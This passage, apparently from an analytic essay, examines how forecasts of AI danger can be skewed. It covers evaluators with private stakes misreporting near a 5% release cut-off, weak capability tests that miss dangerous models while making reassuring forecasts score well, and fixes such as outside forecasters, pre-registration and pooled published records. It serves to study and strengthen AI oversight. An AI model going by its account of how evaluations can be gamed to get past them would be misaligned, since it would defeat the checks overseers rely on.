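Boutilier subtracts the forecaster's private gain from her payment. An evaluator who stands to gain $50,000 from a release would be paid $50,000 less if it went ahead. This cancels her outside interest, so an ordinary proper score works again. But the decision maker has to know how large that interest is. Boutilier shows that if the decision maker can only place it within a range $50,000 wide, the evaluator can still gain as much as $50,000 by lying. Under the bonus above, an evaluator who believes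 the probability is 25% loses $40,000 by reporting just under 5%, so a $50,000 gain is enough to make her do it.

The temptation to misreport is greatest near the cut-off, where, as Boutilier notes, a wrong decision does little damage on average. This limits the harm when private interests are small, but a forecaster with a large interest can also have reason to hide a 60% risk. Boutilier therefore advises asking forecasters whose interests match the decision maker's or are small compared with her own stake. A company forecasting its own flagship model fits neither description well.

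An evaluator whose employer grades her only on released models gains by exaggerating the danger, while a company that profits from release gains by understating it. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### Weak tests make reassuring forecasts look right

A developer can also influence the outcome its forecasts are judged against, because it often runs the tests. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model the effects of limited testing. They place dangers on a scale from 0 to 10 and estimate a model's danger by the highest level any test detects. In their model, tests never give false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

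How far it falls short depends on the sensitivity of the tests. If tests detect danger at a constant rate k per unit of the scale, the estimate is too low by about 1/k on average. A model that is d units past a threshold escapes notice with probability

e^(−kd).

Bova and colleagues set the threshold at 5 and let models advance from 0 to 10, one unit per time step. The table compares sensitive tests (k = 2) with weak ones (k = 0.5), first with constant sensitivity and then with sensitivity dropping to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if nobody had funded harder tests.

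| Tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay if detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive throughout | Almost zero | 0.5 steps |
| Weak throughout | 8% | 1.5 steps |
| Sensitive up to level 6 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| Weak up to level 6 | About 40% | 1.27 steps |

The average measured delay gets shorter when testing gets worse, because it covers only the crossings that somebody detected and the slowest detections drop out. This is another case of the selective labels problem. A developer that published only its average delay would appear to have improved.

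The numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues say that the sensitivity of real tests is hard to work out, and their model leaves out false positives, which could push estimates the other way. But when tests miss dangerous models, a proper score based on the test results can favor the worse forecast of danger. Suppose ten of 100 models are dangerous and the tests miss four of them. An evaluator who says 6% for every model looks perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.056. One who correctly says 10% looks too cautious and gets a slightly worse score of 0.058.

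Bova and colleagues describe several pressures that could weaken testing even if no one lies about a probability. Competition to release first leaves less time and money for testing the most severe dangers. Staff facing a deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false positive, then add tests to justify the dismissal. Companies may also report risks only after applying safeguards, which hides how capable the underlying model is.

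### Outside forecasters, registered forecasts and published scores

Defenders of forecasting can reply that other fields also have experts with a stake in the outcome, and that institutions can limit the damage. The most direct way is to have outsiders make the forecasts, as Abaluck proposes. An outsider with no shares in the developer has less to gain from a release. But if the developer chooses and pays her, she may want to be hired again. An outsider who relies on the developer's test results will also repeat any bias in them, so she needs enough access to run her own tests.

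Developers can also register forecasts before testing begins. For new tests, Bova and colleagues recommend recording which results would suggest that current danger estimates are accurate and which would suggest that they are too low. A developer might predict that a model will fail at least nine of ten harder tasks, and agree in advance that three successes would mean its estimates were too low. Staff would then find it harder to explain away a warning. But registration can't make a weak test more sensitive or reveal a risk that no test covers.

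Published scores would let outsiders look for signs of manipulation, but only if developers also published the forecasts that never resolved. Otherwise an evaluator could improve her record by having models that are hard to forecast held back from release. A full list would show how many forecasts never resolved and whether they had anything in common.

The record might also show many forecasts just below 5% and very few just above it, which would give readers reason to suspect that someone had adjusted them to permit a release. One developer makes too few release decisions for this pattern to be clear, so companies would have to pool their records and use comparable cut-offs. A company could also avoid the pattern by reporting 3% instead of 4.9%. In the bonus example, that would raise the cost of hiding a 10% risk from $2,500 to $4,900, which is still trivial compared with the value of a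 release.
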